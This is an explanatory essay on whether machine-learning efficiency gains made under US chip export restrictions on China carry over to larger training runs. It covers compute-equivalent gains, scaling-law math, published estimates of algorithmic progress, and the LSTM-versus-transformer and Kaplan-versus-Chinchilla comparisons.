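# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress, and whether efficiency gained under chip scarcity carries over to large clusters

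## Training compute, efficiency gains and the chip restrictions on China

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for training a model, as distinct from growth in hardware or data. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. Progress is scale-dependent when the share of computation saved changes with the size of the training run. A method might save half the computation in a small run but three quarters, or none, in a large one.

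This distinction became politically important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories had fewer or slower chips than their American rivals, and some published ways to train strong models with less compute. The best known of these laboratories is DeepSeek, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. A laboratory that learned to save compute when chips were scarce stands to gain a great deal from more chips if its savings hold at any scale, but less, and perhaps much less, if they do not.

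### Compute, loss and the compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for most language models is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

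Training lowers the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token. As training compute grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law and often write as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The scaling exponent, α, sets how fast the rest of the loss, called the reducible error, falls as compute grows. Such exponents are small. With α = 0.1, doubling compute lowers the reducible error by only about 7 percent, and halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. A small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute, which is one reason to express improvements in terms of compute rather than loss.

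The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is how many times as much training compute an old method needs to match a new method's performance. If the old method, called the reference algorithm, reaches a certain loss after 2 × 10²² FLOP and the new one reaches the same loss after 10²² FLOP, the gain is 2. That figure applies to one pair of methods at one level of performance, and it could be different in a run a thousand times larger.

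Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, and most headline estimates of AI progress rely on some version of it. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months for 12 years. That makes 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses Epoch AI's estimates of 3x a year from algorithms and 4.6x a year from computing resources. It multiplies them to get 13.8x a year, then compounds that over four years into an improvement of more than 36,000 times by the end of 2028. CSIS calls this calculation highly oversimplified. One simplification is multiplying the two rates, which is valid only if the algorithmic gains still hold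 in the much larger training runs that the extra hardware makes possible.

### Operations, utilization and traffic

A laboratory pays for chips by the hour rather than by the FLOP, and it can reduce those hours in more than one way.

Training may take fewer operations to reach the same result if it uses cleaner data, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, or a mixture of experts (MoE), a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token.

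It can also use more of each chip's capacity. FLOP utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves, and it is usually far below 100 percent. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP above would need about 8,300 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization and about 6,700 at 50 percent. The bill falls by a fifth, but the number of operations is unchanged, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1, meaning no gain.

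Efficiency gains can also come from storing and moving less data. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, and link bandwidth is the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Engineers spread a large model over many chips, which have to swap intermediate results at every step of training. If a step consists of 0.6 seconds of arithmetic followed by 0.4 seconds of exchange, the chips compute for 60 percent of the time. Halving the link speed lengthens the exchange to 0.8 seconds and lowers that share to 43 percent. If the engineers then halve the number of bytes sent, the share returns to 60 percent, again with no change in the FLOP count.

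FLOP-based measures such as the compute-equivalent gain capture only the reduction in operations. Better utilization and less traffic between chips reduce chip-hours, cost and training time. A single change often affects more than one of operations, utilization and traffic. For example, a mixture of experts saves operations but tends to add traffic, because data for each token must travel to the chips that hold the parameters it needs. A laboratory with slow links may therefore save less time and money than the reduction in FLOP suggests.

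Figures in chip-hours have the opposite problem, since they lump everything together. DeepSeek's well-known cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model is an example. CSIS traced it to 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an estimated $2 an hour. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain from that number requires knowing how many operations the chips performed in those hours and how many an older method would have needed.

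### The export rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first American rules, of 7 October 2022, set thresholds on a chip's total processing power and its interconnect bandwidth. Government sources told CSIS that officials knew the thresholds would bar Nvidia's A100, then the market leader, and its upcoming successor, the H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one threshold while exceeding the other.

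Nvidia needed far less time. Its chips contain small electrical fuses, which the company can blow after manufacture to disable a defective or redundant part. According to industry sources who spoke to CSIS, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to bring the link speed below the threshold without reducing their processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, took minor re-engineering. Both are bandwidth-capped chips, with slower data links than the originals but the same arithmetic speed. The news site The Information, cited by CSIS, reported that they were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale.

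Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It changed the thresholds in October 2023, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this sum includes chips that few people use for AI. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the rules existed.

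Nvidia responded to the new thresholds by making the opposite sacrifice in the H20, which keeps fast links and high memory bandwidth but gives up most of the H100's arithmetic speed. RAND's analysts put its computational performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. Tom's Hardware gave a range of 3.3 to 6.69 times, depending on the data format, in *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Memory bandwidth matters most for running a finished model for users, so the H20 suited that work better than training. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

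In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia did not cut it down for the Chinese market. A rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the earlier presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity that goes to US customers, third-party testing in the United States, and a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

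The table compares rated speeds with those of the H100, which Nvidia has never been free to sell in China.

| Chip | Legal sale to China | Arithmetic speed | Link bandwidth | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Until October 2023 | Not cut, but about a third of the H100's, because the A100 is an older design | Cut, to less than half of the H100's | Not cut, but lower than the H100's |
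| H800 | Until October 2023 | Same in the formats used for AI training | Cut, to less than half | Same |
| H20 | After the October 2023 rules, except April to July 2025 | Cut, by a factor of up to 6.7 | Same | Slightly higher |
| H200 | By licence since January 2026 | Same | Same | Higher |

The cuts left the H800 short of bandwidth between chips and the H20 short of arithmetic throughput, so engineers have different things to economise on. Methods that send fewer bytes between chips help a lot on an H800. RAND's analysts wrote that the H800 matched the performance of the H100. That is fair for a single chip, but whether it holds in a large training run depends on how much time the chips spend waiting for one another.

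### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Chinese companies have formally had access to a full-strength chip of the H100's generation for about a year, but few of those chips seem to have reached them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips that companies had requested, according to congressional data in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong.

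Nvidia's sales of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to Chinese customers then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

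Beijing has been holding the chips back as well. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, two unnamed people said in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One of them said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Sales of $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, but an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for about $900,000. Most of the chips in Hong Kong, if there are that many, cannot have been part of that quarter's sales. The server's price had roughly tripled in a year, which suggests that the shortage is real.

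American policy on the H200 has not formally changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he did not expect it to change and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The debate over the licences continues. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that a congressional committee disclosed in early December that Alibaba and ByteDance had commented on the draft licence conditions through Nvidia.

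A laboratory that cannot import chips can rent them in another country, but the US government now restricts this too. The Commerce Department announced the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is there, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later turns them over to such a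 customer. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government saw a risk of diversion.

### Two questions

The large legal supply of chips has mostly not arrived, and people disagree about what would happen if it did. Much of the dispute conflates two questions that can have different answers.

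To test whether a published method yields a larger gain at scale, a developer could apply it on a full-specification cluster, meaning a large group of linked chips whose specifications were not cut to meet export rules. The developer would then compare the method's compute-equivalent gain on that cluster with the gain its inventors measured. The result does not depend on who invented the method or what hardware they used. RAND's analysts assumed that such gains do carry over, and that American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train still more powerful models.

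Access to hardware strongly affects whether a lab can discover a method in the first place. A compute-constrained lab, one whose experiments and training runs are limited by the chips it can obtain, may never see a benefit that appears only in large runs, or may suspect one and be unable to check. The same RAND analysts argued that scarcity may encourage work on efficiency but also restricts the experiments through which people discover and test new methods. Such a lab could, with little compute, find a method that loses its value in a large run, and miss one that would be very valuable there.

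## The view that an algorithmic gain is a fixed multiplier

Most estimates of algorithmic progress start by assuming a constant gain, meaning that a better method reduces the training compute needed to reach any level of capability by the same factor. If the factor is 2 for a run of 10²² FLOP, it is also 2 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models built by the same method fall roughly along a rising line, and a better method moves that line to the left without changing its slope.

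The scaling law L(C) = E + A · C^(−α) expresses the same idea. If a new method has a constant gain of g, its loss at compute C is the loss that the old method would reach at g · C:

L_new(C) = E + A · (g · C)^(−α) = E + (A · g^(−α)) · C^(−α)

The constant in front gets smaller, while the irreducible loss E and the exponent α stay the same. The product g · C is the effective compute.

If an algorithmic gain is a fixed multiplier, it carries over fully to larger clusters. Suppose a compute-constrained lab finds methods with a combined gain of 4 while it is limited to runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. It trains as if it had 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With ten times as many chips, it would train as if it had 4 × 10²⁵. A rival with a hundred times the compute that copied the methods would get the same factor of 4. Gains would also be easy to measure, because a gain found in a small run would be the same in a large one.

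### A gain measured at AlexNet's level

In an early measurement of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The target was AlexNet's score on the ImageNet benchmark, where its five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. They trained most of the later designs themselves from public code and counted the operations each one needed to reach that score. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

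Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs over the same period, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They defined effective compute by how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the biggest systems of 2018. But they measured the factor of 25 at a level of performance that a 2012 model had already reached. It applies to the biggest runs only if the gain is the same at every scale.

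They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They thought their 25-fold estimate was probably too low, partly because machine translation had become 61 times more efficient in three years. They also warned that gains might combine in ways that are hard to predict.

Hernandez and Brown also tested a harder target, the accuracy of the later classifier ResNet-50, and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months, close to the original 16. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy threshold, with easy thresholds making progress look smaller. A fixed multiplier would reduce the compute needed by the same factor at easy and hard thresholds.

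### Amodei's compute multipliers

At least one large developer, Anthropic, describes its own work in these terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier AI company regularly discovers "compute multipliers". Many are small, about 1.2x, some are about 2x, and once in a while one is about 10x. Ten of the 1.2x multipliers would compound to about 6x. In Amodei's example, a 2x multiplier halves the cost at both scales, from $10 million to $5 million for one coding score and from $100 million to $50 million for a higher score.

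Amodei cited his team's 2020 figure of 1.68x a year, equivalent to a 16-month halving time, and guessed that the pace had risen to about 4x. By that standard, he found DeepSeek-V3 unremarkable. A year of ordinary progress would cut costs by 3 to 4 times, and he judged V3 to be about 2x behind the American models on the scaling curve, so a training cost about 8x below theirs would be on trend. He also expected American and Chinese laboratories to apply DeepSeek's innovations to multi-billion-dollar runs and get better models from them. This forecast assumes that the gains carry over fully to larger runs, but he gave no measurements to support it. The assumption also fits his case for export controls, since it implies that extra chips would multiply the efficiency gains DeepSeek has already made.

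Amodei measures his multipliers in dollars and includes gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any experience of training language models, argues that including these gains invites double-counting. If a developer runs its chips at 60 percent utilization and then buys more, communication problems in the bigger cluster might lower utilization to 40 percent. Engineers who bring it back to 60 percent might record a 1.5x multiplier. Multiplying that by the growth in chips would overstate the improvement, because the developer has ended up with more chips at the old utilization. Such gains are also limited, since utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. The post guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10x in total, excluding the transformer (the architecture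 behind most current language models) and the correct choice of its settings. Amodei did not list his multipliers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of his 4x the objection removes.

### Estimating a rate from published models

For language models, researchers have mostly worked from results that others had already published. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had scores on standard text-prediction tests. They used a scaling law with separate terms for a model's parameters, N, and its training tokens, D, and let each become more productive with the calendar year, Y:

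L = A / (N · e^(p·Y))^α + B / (D · e^(q·Y))^β

Here p and q are the yearly rates at which better methods raise the effective number of parameters (N) and tokens (D). Because compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q for a model of fixed size. The preferred version had no term for irreducible loss, which the data could not determine.

The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of roughly 3x a year, about the rate that RAND's analysts compounded over 12 years. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it comes to about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data. They cautioned that some innovations may stop helping in larger runs and that others may do little in small ones. Their formula cannot represent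 these effects, because it lets the gain depend on a model's date but not on its compute.

The same assumption shapes their estimate of the gain from the transformer. They modeled the transformer as lowering the loss by a fixed proportion at every scale, and estimated nearly the same gain at 10²² FLOP (6.6x) as at 10²⁵ FLOP (7.2x).

Even the average rate is hard to estimate, because training compute and calendar time rose together. For example, the reducible error of leading models might fall by 20 percent a year while their compute quadruples. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, the extra compute explains a fall of 13 percent, and better methods must have supplied a gain of about 2.3x a year. If the exponent is 0.05, compute explains a fall of only 7 percent, and the implied gain is about 22x a year. Both cases fit the same observations, and distinguishing them requires data from models that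 were unusually large or small for their date. Epoch AI, the research organisation where much of the work was done, acknowledged in its summary of the paper that the joint rise makes the two contributions hard to separate.

The data also did not clearly show whether methods had changed the exponent itself. Ho and colleagues tried versions that let the exponent change over time. These were slightly worse at predicting models left out of the fit, typically explaining 88 to 91 percent of the variation, against about 91 percent for the preferred version. If the exponent changes, the gain varies with compute, so the dataset is only weak evidence for a constant gain over a varying one.

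Laboratories also choose how much compute to use, which can bias the estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula assigns every laboratory the same quality of methods in a given year, although some are clearly ahead. If the better laboratories also train on more data, the fit attributes part of the gain from their methods to the data. The estimated exponent is then too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. But a laboratory with better methods might use less data because it is already ahead, which would reverse the errors. Whitfill considered the direction of the bias hard to know.

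The error could be large. Ho and colleagues estimated the data exponent, β, at about 0.04, while experiments that held the algorithm fixed found a value of about 0.37. The rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by the exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Applied to an entire 3x annual gain, that correction would leave only about 13 percent a year. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

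Whitfill ran simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when dataset size and the unobserved quality of a laboratory's methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These results depend on how much the simulations assume laboratories differ. But if a correlation of −0.5 only about doubles the estimate, something else probably accounts for much of the ninefold gap.

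### Current estimates

More recent work uses benchmark scores instead of text-prediction loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score, which they related to training compute:

capability = k · ln(C) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each assumed to use one training recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

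The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on the slope, k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a slope of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20x. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 figure as suspect, and each family contributed only four models, so the difference may be noise. Using one k for every method assumes that the lines are parallel. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the true rate might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but had too little data to test this.

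Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, measures something narrower, the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had set a new low for training compute and fitted a line through them. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

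Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, with no steady trend from low capability to high. A commenter on Scher's full post took this spread as evidence that the method was unreliable, and suspected that the result depended on two models known for heavy use of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the average fell to 44x. Scher accepted the commenter's other point, that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. Catch-up can also be faster than progress at the frontier, because latecomers can train on the outputs of a model that got there first, which is called distillation. A fast catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how much the same methods would add to a record-size run.

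In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, first author on both Epoch AI papers, gave a personal estimate of algorithmic progress of 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate covers all training, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. He added that his figure might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
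|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute for a given text-prediction loss, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%); 1.5x to 64x on updated data |
| Amodei | Cost of a given capability, a guess for early 2025 | About 4x | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute for a given capability score, leading models | About 6x | 1x to 50x across the Llama families |
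| MIRI (Scher) | Compute to repeat a capability already reached, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x; forecast of 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) for the forecast |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training compute for a given capability, a judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

### A million-fold gain between similar models

Ho's own estimate of 10x a year puzzled him. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the gain between them would be about a millionfold. If the gain were the same at every scale, matching a 10²⁴ FLOP run that used V3's methods would take about 10³⁰ FLOP with GPT-2's. V3 is a mixture of experts and has newer versions of some components, but the two models' algorithms are not very different, and Ho could not see how such changes would produce a gain that large.

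The puzzle is smaller if the rate is lower. At 3x a year, the gain over six years is about 700x. Ho also allows that progress may have sped up recently, in which case 10x a year is too high for the earlier years.

If the gain were a constant factor of a million, it should also be possible to match GPT-2 with a millionth of its compute. The nearest comparison is nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for the original seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6x of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100x, or about 1.9x a year, includes better data and better use of the chips. This is far below a million, though someone may yet train an equivalent model more cheaply.

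Ho offers two explanations. One is that much of the measured progress came from better training data. The other is that the gain was never a fixed multiplier, because a few methods save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. The evidence for this second explanation comes mainly from small-scale experiments at MIT. Ho thinks both were important but is not sure that either fully accounts for the numbers.

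## How an efficiency gain can change with training compute

The MIT experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) are the main evidence for Ho's second explanation. A gain that varies with scale takes more than one number to describe, so the paper defines the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function of training compute, f(C). The old method with compute C and the new method with compute C/f(C) reach the same performance.

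If f(10²⁰) = 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to do what the old one does with 10²⁰. Most published gains, including Hernandez and Brown's 44x for EfficientNet-b0, are the value of such a function at a single level of compute.

### Two scaling curves with different slopes

Suppose that both methods have the same irreducible loss, and that their reducible losses follow power laws with different constants and exponents:

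old method: A · C^(−a)

new method: B · C^(−b)

The new method, with compute C/f, matches the old one when

B · (C/f)^(−b) = A · C^(−a)

Rearranging gives (C/f)^b = (B/A) · C^a. Taking the b-th root gives C/f = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b), and therefore

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is the same at every level of compute only if a = b, which is the case of the fixed multiplier in the previous section. If b is larger than a, the gain grows without limit as training runs get larger. If b is smaller than a, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, at which point the new method needs more compute than the old one.

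On a chart of reducible loss against training compute with logarithmic axes, each method follows a falling straight line, and the efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the two lines. The gain is constant if the lines are parallel, but if their slopes differ even slightly, it keeps growing after they cross. Exponents of 0.090 and 0.093 would be hard to tell apart in most experiments, but the gain between them grows 1.6-fold over a millionfold rise in compute.

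The function is not always defined. If the new method levels off at a higher loss than the old method can reach, no amount of compute lets the new method match the old method's lowest loss. The formula avoids this by giving both methods the same irreducible loss.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to small training runs of two designs. One was the transformer. The other was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before the transformer. They found a = 0.067 and A = 39.7 for the LSTM, and b = 0.093 and B = 86.2 for the transformer. With these values the formula becomes roughly

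f(C) = 0.00024 · C^0.28

The transformer has both a larger constant and a larger exponent than the LSTM, so it does worse at low compute and better at high compute. If the curves held at very small scales, they would cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, a tiny amount by modern standards, and the LSTM would be better below that. Ho and colleagues similarly remarked in 2024 that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the transformer at small scales.

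The gain "at 10²² FLOP" is ambiguous because the two matched runs use different amounts of compute. In f(C), C is the old method's compute. If C is instead the new method's compute, we can calculate how much the old method would need to match it, and the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1). The table gives both versions of the gain.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the transformer uses this much |
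|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7x | 15x |
| 10¹⁸ | 26x | 91x |
| 10²² | 340x | 3,200x |

The gain rises 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's. Both columns come from the same pair of curves. A transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, while an LSTM would need about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. Two people who agree on the curves could therefore report gains at 10²² FLOP that differ almost tenfold, depending on which model's compute they fix.

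The bottom row is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 50,000 times less than 10²² FLOP.

### What a changing gain does to effective compute

Any calculation of effective compute has to use the gain at the size of the run being assessed. Applying the 91x transformer advantage measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP to a run of 10²² FLOP would give 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP of LSTM-equivalent compute. According to the curves, the right figure is about 36 times higher.

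A gain that changes with scale also changes how much effective compute extra chips provide. If the gain is constant, ten times the compute means ten times the effective compute. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, so ten times the compute means about 24 times the effective compute. If a gain instead halved with every tenfold increase in the new method's compute, ten times the compute would mean only five times the effective compute. A laboratory gains no edge from this over a rival that uses the same method, because the rival's multiplier changes in the same way.

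In their 2025 work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line relating compute to capability. An efficiency gain that is constant across compute levels raises the whole line, adding the same amount of capability at any budget. A gain that grows with compute makes the line steeper, adding more at large budgets than at small ones. In a rough look at the data, Ho and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of training compute and measured how fast the best scores rose in each. The rates varied from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with a median of about 0.4. They showed no steady trend between 10²³ and 10^26.6 FLOP, but some bands held only three models, so this is weak evidence either way.

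Researchers disagree about how often a new method changes the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues list several earlier studies that found little change across architectures or optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training). In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured a large difference between optimizers, with exponents of about 0.31 for one sophisticated optimizer and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. They used random-feature regression, a simplified setting that theorists use to study scaling, and their exponents describe how error falls with model size rather than with compute. They leave open whether the difference carries over to large language models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports architectural changes that raise the exponent in language-model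 training.

### Kaplan's split and Chinchilla's

Even without a better architecture or optimizer, a gain can vary with scale because of how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues attributed Kaplan's result partly to the small size of the models in his tests and partly to how his team counted parameters and started each run.

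To calculate what the change was worth, Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as correct:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For each budget C, they worked out the N and D that Kaplan's rule prescribes and put them into the formula to get a loss. They then calculated how much compute the best possible split would need to reach the same loss. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain:

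f(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little text. Under Kaplan's rule, parameters grow quickly with the training budget and text grows slowly. As the budget increases, the first term therefore almost vanishes while the second barely falls, and the model becomes too big for the amount of text it is trained on.

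| Training compute under Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x |
| 10²¹ | 1.8x |
| 10²² | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 7x |

Just below 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules prescribe the same model, so the gain is exactly 1×, meaning no improvement. A laboratory that compared them at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would see a small gain shrink as compute increased. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

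No single pair of exponents can produce this curve, because under Kaplan's rule the loss is a sum of two power laws and its slope changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues offer a simple power law as an approximation for very large runs, but at 10²³ FLOP the full equation gives a value about 2.5 times as high.

The calculation probably overstates how much developers gained in practice. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the benefit at 1.75x for a model of GPT-2's scale and 4x for one of the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. At PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the full equation gives about 26x. But that figure assumes the developer would have followed a rule that called for 2.3 trillion parameters and less than 180 billion tokens. Google did not follow that rule exactly, and used fewer than a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text.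 Putting PaLM's real numbers into Hoffmann's formula gives a gain of about 3.7x, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

### What a small test would get wrong

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* divides innovations into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. Compute-dependent innovations follow several patterns, each of which can mislead a lab in a different way. The hypothetical cases below involve a compute-constrained lab whose test runs are limited to 10²⁰ FLOP and which wants to know what a method would do in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

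A method with a constant gain of 2 halves the compute needed at both 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but its absolute improvement in loss shrinks as compute grows. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the method lowers reducible loss by 6.7 percent at every scale. If the old method's reducible loss is 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP, the improvement is 0.067. At 10²⁴ FLOP, where the old method's reducible loss has fallen to 0.4, the improvement is only 0.027. Engineers often look at loss rather than compute, so someone who tracked loss across a few test runs might wrongly conclude that the method was losing its value.

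When a method's gain grows with compute, the likely mistake is to discard it after a small-scale test. Suppose a new architecture has a gain of 0.9 at 10²⁰ FLOP, meaning it needs 11 percent more compute than the standard design. If the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches about 14x at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a laboratory that tested only at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a design slightly worse than the one it already had.

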